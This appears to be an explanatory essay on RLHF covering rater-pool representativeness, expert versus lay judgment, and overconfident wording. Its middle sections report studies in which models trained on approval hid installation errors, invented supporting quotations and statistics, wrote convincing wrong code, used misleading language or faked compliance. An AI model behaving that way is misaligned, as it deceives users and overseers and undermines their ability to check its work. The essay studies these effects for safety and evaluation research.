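In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about whose preferences they had used to train InstructGPT. Their contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, who had been admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that these customers might want different things from the people who used the customers' products, and they did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

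Two contractors who compared the same answers agreed about 73% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, contractors matched the preferences of the people who wrote the prompts at most about 86% of the time on average.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the contractors who produced its training data. Contractors who had produced none of that data preferred its answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had, and they agreed with each other 77% of the time. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

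The small drop shows that the reward model had learned preferences that the contractors shared. But the new contractors came from the same suppliers as the old ones, so the tests could not show whether users shared those preferences too.

### How a rater pool can outvote the users

An invented example shows what such a test can miss. Suppose that 70% of people who know a subject well prefer a short answer to a detailed one, but only 30% of newcomers do. Experienced people make up 80% of the raters and 40% of the users. The share of each group that prefers the short answer is then:

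Raters: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Users: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The reward model learns to score short answers about 0.49 higher than detailed ones. If the starting model wrote both kinds equally often, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would write short answers 99% of the time, although 54% of users prefer detailed ones. New raters from the same pool would also favour short answers, so a test like OpenAI's would not reveal the mismatch with users.

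Replacing the raters' majority with the users' majority would help less than one might expect.

| What determines the length | What the model writes | Users who get the length they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| The raters' majority | Short answers for everyone | 46% |
| The users' majority | Detailed answers for everyone | 54% |
| The majority in each user's group | Short for experienced users, detailed for newcomers | 70% |
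| Each user's own preference | Whichever the user prefers | 100% |

A perfectly representative pool gains eight percentage points here. Most of the remaining loss comes from giving everyone the same kind of answer.

### How much the choice of people matters in practice

The PRISM dataset, in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings, links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples that they tried to match to the census. Participants described their backgrounds and values in a survey, then held about six conversations each on topics they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes an answer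 good.

Participants rated answers to their own prompts, so nobody had to guess what someone else wanted. The ranking of the models still depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could ask anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

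Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. The collective preference varied so much between random samples of 100 participants that it was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation across participants, but people from different places may still have asked different questions within each type.

They also used a simulation to examine who benefits when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They took the group's favourite model and looked at how other people had rated it. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than larger groups to choose a model that the wider population liked less. In the US sample, 100 men made a worse choice for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. A group of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for participants who were not white, which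 the average rating alone would not show.

Even the best model for the US sample was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time. Participants usually chose among four models, so chance would give 25%, and a majority is hard to win. The result still fits the invented example, because however carefully a developer chooses a single model, many people will prefer a different one. The models date from 2023 and had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the particular rankings are only of historical interest.

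Newer data suggest that age deserves more attention than it usually gets. HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records voters' backgrounds, had 174,000 votes on 33 models when *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) described it. According to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Models of similar quality can swap places over tiny differences, so these numbers don't measure how strongly the groups disagree, but they suggest that a developer who balanced a rater pool only by ethnicity and politics could miss a larger source of disagreement.

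Differences in how groups rate responses can also affect the models trained on those ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated models' responses. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservative participants rated them 28% higher for emotional awareness than liberal participants did. When the researchers trained models on different groups' preferences, the models behaved differently.

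Demographic categories may miss differences in how people like to work. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 32 students do four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The two models' average helpfulness ratings were almost the same, at 3.87 and 3.85 out of 5. But among students whom a personality test classed as analytical "Rationals", GPT-4 averaged 4.3 and Claude 3.7, while among imaginative "Idealists", GPT-4 averaged 3.6 and Claude 4.4. Only four students of each type used each model, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of the pattern. The study gives stronger evidence that an average can hide opposite preferences than it does that these personality types predict those preferences.

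### What experts notice and other raters miss

Expertise is different from taste, because a person who lacks expertise may overlook something in an answer that they would have cared about. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this for emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They took about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice and had GPT-5.6 reply as a friend, as a therapist and with no assigned role. Compared with replies without a role, both personas gave more comfort. The friend also agreed more often with the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist agreed less often and offered more alternative interpretations.

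Two clinically trained annotators and 94 lay raters then looked for these behaviours in a smaller set of replies. Both annotators found 30 instances of endorsement, in which the reply agreed with the writer's account or moral judgments or intensified the emotion. A majority of the lay raters noticed 18 of them, or 60%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78. A reward model trained on such ratings would score the two kinds of reply almost equally, although one kind is more likely to reinforce a mistaken grievance.

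With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%. The experts also found endorsement hard to judge. Their agreement with each other was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the lay raters' average agreed with the experts' average about equally well, at 0.41. So part of the gap may come from the difficulty of the judgment. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, since some writers really have been treated unfairly.

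*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a starker disagreement. In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, but no two experts disagreed in this way.

Hiring experts may not bring labels closer to users' own judgments, because most users are not experts. Lay raters may predict quite well what users will like, while experts are more likely to notice what could harm them. A developer has to decide whether labels should measure what users like or what is good for them, since users may prefer an answer that doesn't help them.

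### What recruitment, personalisation and guidelines can fix

Wider recruitment addresses the make-up of the rater pool, but a developer may not need new raters, because it can give more weight to labels from underrepresented groups. In the invented example, each newcomer's label would have to count six times as much as an experienced rater's. The weighted labels would match the users' 46%, but 1,000 of them would give only as much precision as 500 from a representative pool.

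This works only if the developer knows which characteristics matter and how common they are among users. It also assumes that newcomers who rate answers for money want the same things as newcomers who use the model. Some groups may have no raters at all, and weighting can't make up for that. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), includes annotators' ratings of answers to their own prompts, which reduces guesswork about intent. But its creators warn that the preferences may not represent places where nobody speaks English.

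Personalisation could satisfy both groups in the example, but the model would first have to learn what each user wants. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested this with records of real conversations. Models often inferred too much about people, such as that someone was learning French because of a single translation request. They also marked 20% to 40% more facts about the user as relevant than human annotators did. In 54.6% of cases, annotators found the personalised answer no better than a generic one, although LLM judges widely rated the personalised answers as better.

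Those annotators were outsiders, so the users might have judged the answers differently. But knowing more about a user may not be enough. In tests by Li and colleagues, neither showing GPT-6 Astra the simulated users' profiles nor requiring it to ask a clarifying question fully recovered the lost performance.

Written guidelines require raters to set aside some of their own taste. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with three to five annotators per item, had to mark down answers in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments. The language rule works well because almost every user wants a reply they can read. But the right number of comments depends on who will read the code, so any fixed standard will suit some users better than others. Project Lily's rules against flattery similarly replace the contractor's taste with OpenAI's. Such rules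 make labels more uniform and the choice of contractor less important, but they give more influence to the few people who write them.

Guidelines also can't make up for missing expertise. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study used a simplified version of the experts' checklist, which included a direct question about endorsement, and they still missed 40% of the cases that both experts had found.

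## How training on approval can make errors harder to notice

If raters overlook a fault in an answer, they may approve the answer, and training then makes that fault more common. Users who check answers the same way will overlook it too, as the shop owner did in the loan example.

Training on approval rewards correct answers most of the time and penalises the errors that raters catch, but not the ones they miss. After training, most of the remaining errors may therefore be ones that people tend to miss, even though nobody intended this and people judge as carefully as before.

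Suppose an assistant gives 40 wrong answers in 100, 20 with obvious errors and 20 with subtle ones. People accept 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 80% of those with subtle ones. Training on their approval then removes 16 of the obvious errors. Whether this is harmless or harmful depends on what the model writes instead.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | False positive rate | Wrong answers accepted |
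|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 45% | 18 |
| Correct answers replace 16 obvious errors | 4 | 20 | 68% | 16 |
| Subtle errors replace 16 obvious errors | 4 | 36 | 73% | 29 |

If correct answers replace the obvious errors, people accept slightly fewer wrong answers. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right, still rises, but only because subtle errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors. People accept far more wrong answers if subtle errors replace the obvious ones. A model that lacks the knowledge or information to answer correctly can raise its reward only by making its errors more convincing.

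*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the harmful case mathematically. In its main example, an assistant installs software while a person watches the log. The installation fails, and the assistant can either show the error message or hide it. A person who sees no error message doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or left the system untouched. If the person takes the absence of an error message as a good sign, the hidden failure gets a better rating than the visible one, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

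They write G(s) for the true value of a course of events s, and G_obs(s) for the value that a person would expect after seeing only part of it. The person's overestimation is then:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Standard RLHF maximises the average of G_obs rather than G, even with unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the person. They prove that if RLHF then produces a worse model than the best possible one, the model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the model leads people to overestimate its work more than the best model would. In overjustification, it sacrifices some real value to look better, as an assistant might when it clutters its output with needlessly detailed logs. The proof does not show how large either effect is in practice.

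### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on two tasks whose right answers they could establish independently. One used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word pieces a language model reads). The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

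The researchers started with Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs, both first trained to imitate examples. They then applied reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the questions, they used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

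The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. They chose this stand-in because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average. Passing both tests correlated 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, while true correctness correlated only 0.49 with those verdicts. The correlation between two evaluators' verdicts was 0.63.

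Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. The researchers had hired more people but dropped those who did poorly or were careless in a training phase. Each task used 250 problems, and evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, evaluators who were fully confident in their verdict earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was incorrect.

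Correctness barely changed after RLHF, but the evaluators' verdicts did.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Incorrect verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

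The false positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, and people accepted more of the wrong answers after RLHF. This rules out the harmless case in the invented example, where the remaining errors were just as subtle before training.

Training with the task-specific reward made the arguments harder to judge as well as more persuasive. Evaluators did worse than chance. Approval rose by 6 percentage points while incorrect verdicts rose by almost 16, so people must also have rejected more correct answers, about five more in every hundred answers judged.

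Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes judging the model's outputs after RLHF, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators were also no less careful after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

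Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding true correctness instead of approval. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the approval reward made the errors so convincing, not reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers changed

The question-answering model invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it sometimes gave irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it stuck to one answer and supported it with plausible quotations or statistics. In one case, it invented figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. A confident tone may also have helped persuade evaluators.

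After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all three to five unseen tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The trained model's code was harder to follow than the starting model's, with more complex control flow and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that show how a program works. Evaluators therefore relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

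### How many accepted answers are wrong

The false positive rate covers only wrong answers, but users see a mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is right on 60 of 100 questions, and users accept 80% of its right answers. Suppose also that their false positive rate rises from 46.7% before training to 70.2% afterwards, as in the experiment with the general reward model.

| | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
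|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 48 | 18.7 | 28% |
| After training, with more convincing errors | 60 | 48 | 28.1 | 37% |
| After training, with more right answers instead | 88 | 70.4 | 5.6 | 7% |

When the assistant's errors become more convincing, users accept 76 answers instead of 67, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from about 28% to about 37%, although the assistant is no less accurate. A developer who watches only approval would take this for an improvement, because approval would rise by the same amount if the number of right answers went from 60 to 88. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check which answers are correct.

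### Whether the models could have learned to be right

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and reran part of it for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the reward models for the reading questions were given the question, the two options and the model's argument to score, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

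The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model in training saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. If neither the model nor its judge can determine the answer, training can only teach the model to argue well.

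They then corrected the setup for the general reward model. The reward model and the model in training both received the full passage, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model had to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They also kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning step but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for much of the improvement.

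No people judged the answers in this rerun, so it does not show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. But the accuracy gain would matter more to users. If the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, and users had accepted 80% of right answers as before, the share of accepted answers that were wrong would have fallen from 38% to 25%.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published alongside the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, on the forum LessWrong. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They also stress that they never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. The critics object that the original paper describes its method as standard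 RLHF and does not mention the shortened inputs or the withheld passage.

The reply's point about hurried people is fair. Reading a 5,000-token passage at an ordinary speed takes about 15 minutes, five times as long as the evaluators had. A rater who judges a research summary without opening its sources is in a similar position. But a developer would normally let the model itself read the document it is asked about, so the results for the reading questions are better evidence about training where neither the model nor its judge can find the answer than about RLHF in general.

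The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. According to the LessWrong version of the critique, however, these flaws are unlikely to explain most of the effect. The reward is a bigger limitation. It agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other, but it relied on two fixed tests, which are easier to satisfy than a person who can read the program and choose tests that suit it. A developer today would probably run the full set of tests, so the result applies best to work that people spot-check because no complete test exists.

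### Evidence from other models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found a related change in a larger study of older models, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

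In one study, models with further training to follow instructions gave more correct answers than raw models, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Plausible wrong answers can mislead people in a way that obvious non-answers can't. People checking the outputs rarely mistook wrong answers for right ones on only two kinds of task, easy additions and anagrams of a wider range of difficulty, both of which are simple to check. However, some of the models had learned to follow instructions without human feedback, so training on approval can't explain the whole pattern. The newest models in the study date from 2023.

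*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses their top rating, an increase of 48%, but misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by 6%, while unverified claims and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, each rose by about 4%. Approval and misleading language can therefore rise together, though these figures do not measure how often people noticed the misleading language.

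Some evidence also counts against a general link between preference training and deceptive answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measures how often models fake compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that look dangerous but do not work. Versions trained on preferences with DPO faked slightly less often than versions trained only to imitate examples, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison used only six published model versions, so it could have missed a real effect. Faking an answer to a harmful request is also rather different from giving an honest user a more convincing wrong answer.

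Experts still miss many errors in the output of recent AI systems. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a panel of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the panel's ratings and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing an incorrect AI rating and 17% after seeing a correct one, so they often doubted the AI without changing their own rating. Because the errors were planted, the study shows how well people check AI output in 2026, but not how training on approval affects that output.

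### Tools that help people evaluate answers

If raters get help catching more of the subtle errors during training, the model is rewarded less for making them. Help that reaches only users comes after the model has learned which errors raters miss. In both cases, the help has to improve people's judgment when the AI is wrong, and several obvious methods have not done so reliably.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that it was usually but not always right, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. They would have got 75% right by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Doing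 the research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, as one would expect if they mainly looked for confirmation.

In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Neither group did better than the model alone. Both experiments used older models, and a current model might write more useful guidance or more persuasive mistakes.

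Researchers at Google DeepMind judged accuracy better by dividing the work between people and an AI rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and an AI rater with web search could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI rater 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least certain, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater only 60.5%. Giving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

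Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. The only one that clearly improved accuracy was showing people the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% if the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters if it was wrong. Showing them two opposing arguments, a short form of debate, had no clear effect in either case. Quotations probably work better because people still have to decide for themselves what the evidence means.

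With this kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, because people could return from earlier rounds. In a later round, practised people working without assistance brought the combined system to 90.3%. Their individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made results worse. Developers can't assume that a tool that helped beginners will also help experienced raters.

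Model-written critiques have a similar limitation. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Such a critic can still improve the labels, but it isn't clear what the person adds, except in cases where the critic is least reliable.

Developers could also look for signs of error in a model's internal activity instead of in its answers. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that reads this activity. It detected flawed code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF experiment. Tests with deliberately created errors may therefore overstate how well a tool finds the errors that remain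 after training on approval.

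## How confident wording passes from raters to users

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, and a confident tone may have been one reason. "I think it's 6%" gives users more reason to check the answer than "It's 6%" does. If raters score the hedged wording lower, training makes it rarer, and users lose a warning they might have acted on.

### How assertive wording affects raters

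For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers used hidden instructions to ask the models to write either cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or assertively and persuasively, as if they knew it very well. They then asked crowd workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and mark which answers contained factual errors. The researchers also checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

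| Style of answer | Error rate according to crowd workers | Error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style requested | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Factual errors were about twice as common in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, yet crowd workers reported them less than a third as often. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

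The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the error rates they found could be off by about ten percentage points. They also knew what they were testing. But even if the true error rate of the assertive answers was only 14%, crowd workers would still have missed most of the errors.

Another group of workers scored the answers' overall quality, and a third group scored how assertive they were. The correlation between the two scores was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more assured. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

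### Raters dislike hedges more than they like certainty

Raters might favor assertive answers because they like strong claims of certainty or because they dislike hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for both kinds of wording in four public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strong claims of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72% in chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strongly worded ones.

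Raters therefore seem to prefer answers that contain no expression of certainty or uncertainty. The preference is weak, since under the Bradley–Terry formula, choosing hedged answers 9% less often corresponds to a reward gap of at most 0.2. Some of the preference may also be justified, because the counts don't control for whether the hedged answers were worse in other ways.

### What a reward model does with that dislike

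Zhou and colleagues then tested a public reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on the same datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies built from 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strong claims of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

The reward model scored plain replies 5.89 points higher than hedged ones, which implies that people would prefer the plain reply 99.7% of the time. The raters' actual choices were far less lopsided. The test replies were very short, so the opening phrase made up most of the reply, whereas a hedge in a long answer is one feature among many. Some of the hedges, such as "I don't know, maybe it's", also come close to refusing to answer. The scores come from a single reward model and probably exaggerate the penalty for a hedge in a typical conversation.

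Even so, they show how such a gap would affect optimisation. Suppose the starting model hedges half its answers and the reward model takes 5.89 points off every hedged one. At β = 1, the model that maximises the RLHF objective would hedge about one answer in 360. At β = 0.1 it would practically never hedge. Hedges would become this rare even on answers the model is likely to get wrong, because the penalty applies whether or not the hedge is justified. The model would keep hedging doubtful answers as often as before only if the hedged versions scored about 5.9 points higher for some other reason.

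Researchers later found a similar bias in other reward models. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of good and bad answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line stating a confidence score out of ten, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

When two answers differed only in this line, a conventional reward model and a model trained with DPO, which can also score answers, both consistently favoured the one with high confidence, whether the answers were good or bad. When the researchers gave the bad answer high confidence and the good answer low confidence, both models picked the bad answer much more often than before. These tests compared only high with low confidence, so they don't conflict with the finding that plain statements score best.

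The language models tested expressed more confidence after preference training. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence in answers to common-sense questions. In both pairs, the version without preference training used much of the scale, while the version with it mostly gave scores near the top. Zhou and colleagues found that when prompted to express their certainty, GPT-3 and Llama 2 models produced more hedges than strong claims before RLHF and the reverse afterwards. This fits the reward scores, since a model that has to comment on its certainty loses less reward for a strong claim than for a hedge.

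Zhou and colleagues tested nine chat models from 2023. Unless asked to say how sure they were, the models expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers. Answers with strong wording were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. Confident answers were therefore more likely to be right, but nearly half of them were wrong.

### How users respond to plain, certain and hedged answers

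The effect of removing hedges depends largely on whether users treat a plain statement as neutral. To test this, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the US difficult questions about capital cities. Participants saw the beginning of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer, so they had to go by the wording when choosing whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

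People relied on 89% of strongly worded replies, 86% of plain ones and about 10% of hedged ones, so they treated a plain statement almost like a claim of certainty. A reward model that favours plain statements over hedged ones can therefore make users rely on the model more without teaching it to claim certainty.

The averages conceal large differences between phrases.

| How the reply began | Share of people who relied on it |
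|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm completely confident it's" | 100% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which are nearly synonyms, is 32 points. A developer who wants a phrase to convey a particular chance of being right can't assume that people will read it that way.

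Participants gave up nothing by looking up an answer in this task, so they were probably more willing to reject hedged replies than a busy user would be. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran three more versions with scoring, each with 25 new people and 50 questions. Participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong, so relying on all of them would also score zero. Participants now saw the full answer and learned after each question whether they had chosen well.

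When every correct answer was worded strongly and every wrong answer was hedged, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, five wrong answers among the first 20 questions were worded strongly. Participants relied on these confident errors 73% of the time, and their accuracy over those 20 questions was 76%. In the last version, five correct answers were hedged instead, and accuracy over the same stretch was 66%. Misplaced hedges therefore lowered early accuracy at least as much as misplaced certainty did, although only the overconfident version had a clear lasting effect on how well people used later answers. The researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so ordinary users would probably do less well.

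### Why hedging everything does not help

Developers might respond to these results by making models hedge more often, but a hedge on every answer wouldn't help users tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Checking an answer takes the user five minutes and reveals any error, while acting on a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes.

| Where the assistant hedges | What the user does | Answers checked | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes lost |
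|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Accepts everything | 0 | 20 | 600 |
| On all 100 answers | Checks everything | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| On 30 answers, 6 of them wrong | Checks the hedged answers | 30 | 14 | 570 |
| On 30 answers, 15 of them wrong | Checks the hedged answers | 30 | 5 | 300 |

Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5/30, or about 17%. Without useful hedges, every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the user should check all of them. In the last row, a hedged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one only a 7% chance, so the user can skip checking the 70 unhedged answers. In the third row, the assistant hedges just as often, but hedged answers are no more likely to be wrong than the others. A user who trusts those hedges does worse than one who checks everything.

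Users may also stop taking frequent hedges seriously. Japanese speakers hedge more routinely than English speakers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that GPT-4o also hedges more in Japanese than in English. When they asked it to express its certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, while at least 96% in English were moderate or strong. Yet bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. This fits the idea that people discount routine hedges, although these participants' habits came from the language and not from long use of an overcautious assistant.

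Rathi and colleagues also found less reliance on strong wording than Zhou and colleagues had. In a similar task with equally obscure questions, their participants relied on 66% of strongly worded answers in English, compared with 89% in the earlier study. The rate was 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. How much people rely on confident answers therefore varies.

Asking a model to be cautious can also make it refuse more often. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write in an uncertain way, workers marked 24% of answers as refusals, up from 3.5%. Raters who dislike hedges are therefore partly right. If they can see that an answer is correct, a hedge only makes it less useful. Rewarding every hedge would replace overconfidence with excessive caution, so the reward for a hedge has to depend on the answer it accompanies.

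### How developers can reward accurate confidence

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In the first, called PPO-M after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, they take the chosen and the rejected answer from an ordinary preference label and make two copies of each. They add a high confidence score to one copy and a low score to the other. They then train an existing reward model further to minimise this penalty:

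−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Here σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty gets smaller when the reward model scores the chosen answer higher if it comes with high confidence than with low confidence, and scores the rejected answer higher if it comes with low confidence than with high. The developers then use this corrected reward model in the usual RLHF training, and in some prompts they ask the language model to state its confidence.

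The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during training. The developers remove the confidence statement from an answer, score what remains, and compare this score, r, with a running average of recent scores, r_avg. With s as the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the corrected reward is:

r + 2 · (r − r_avg) · (s − 0.5)

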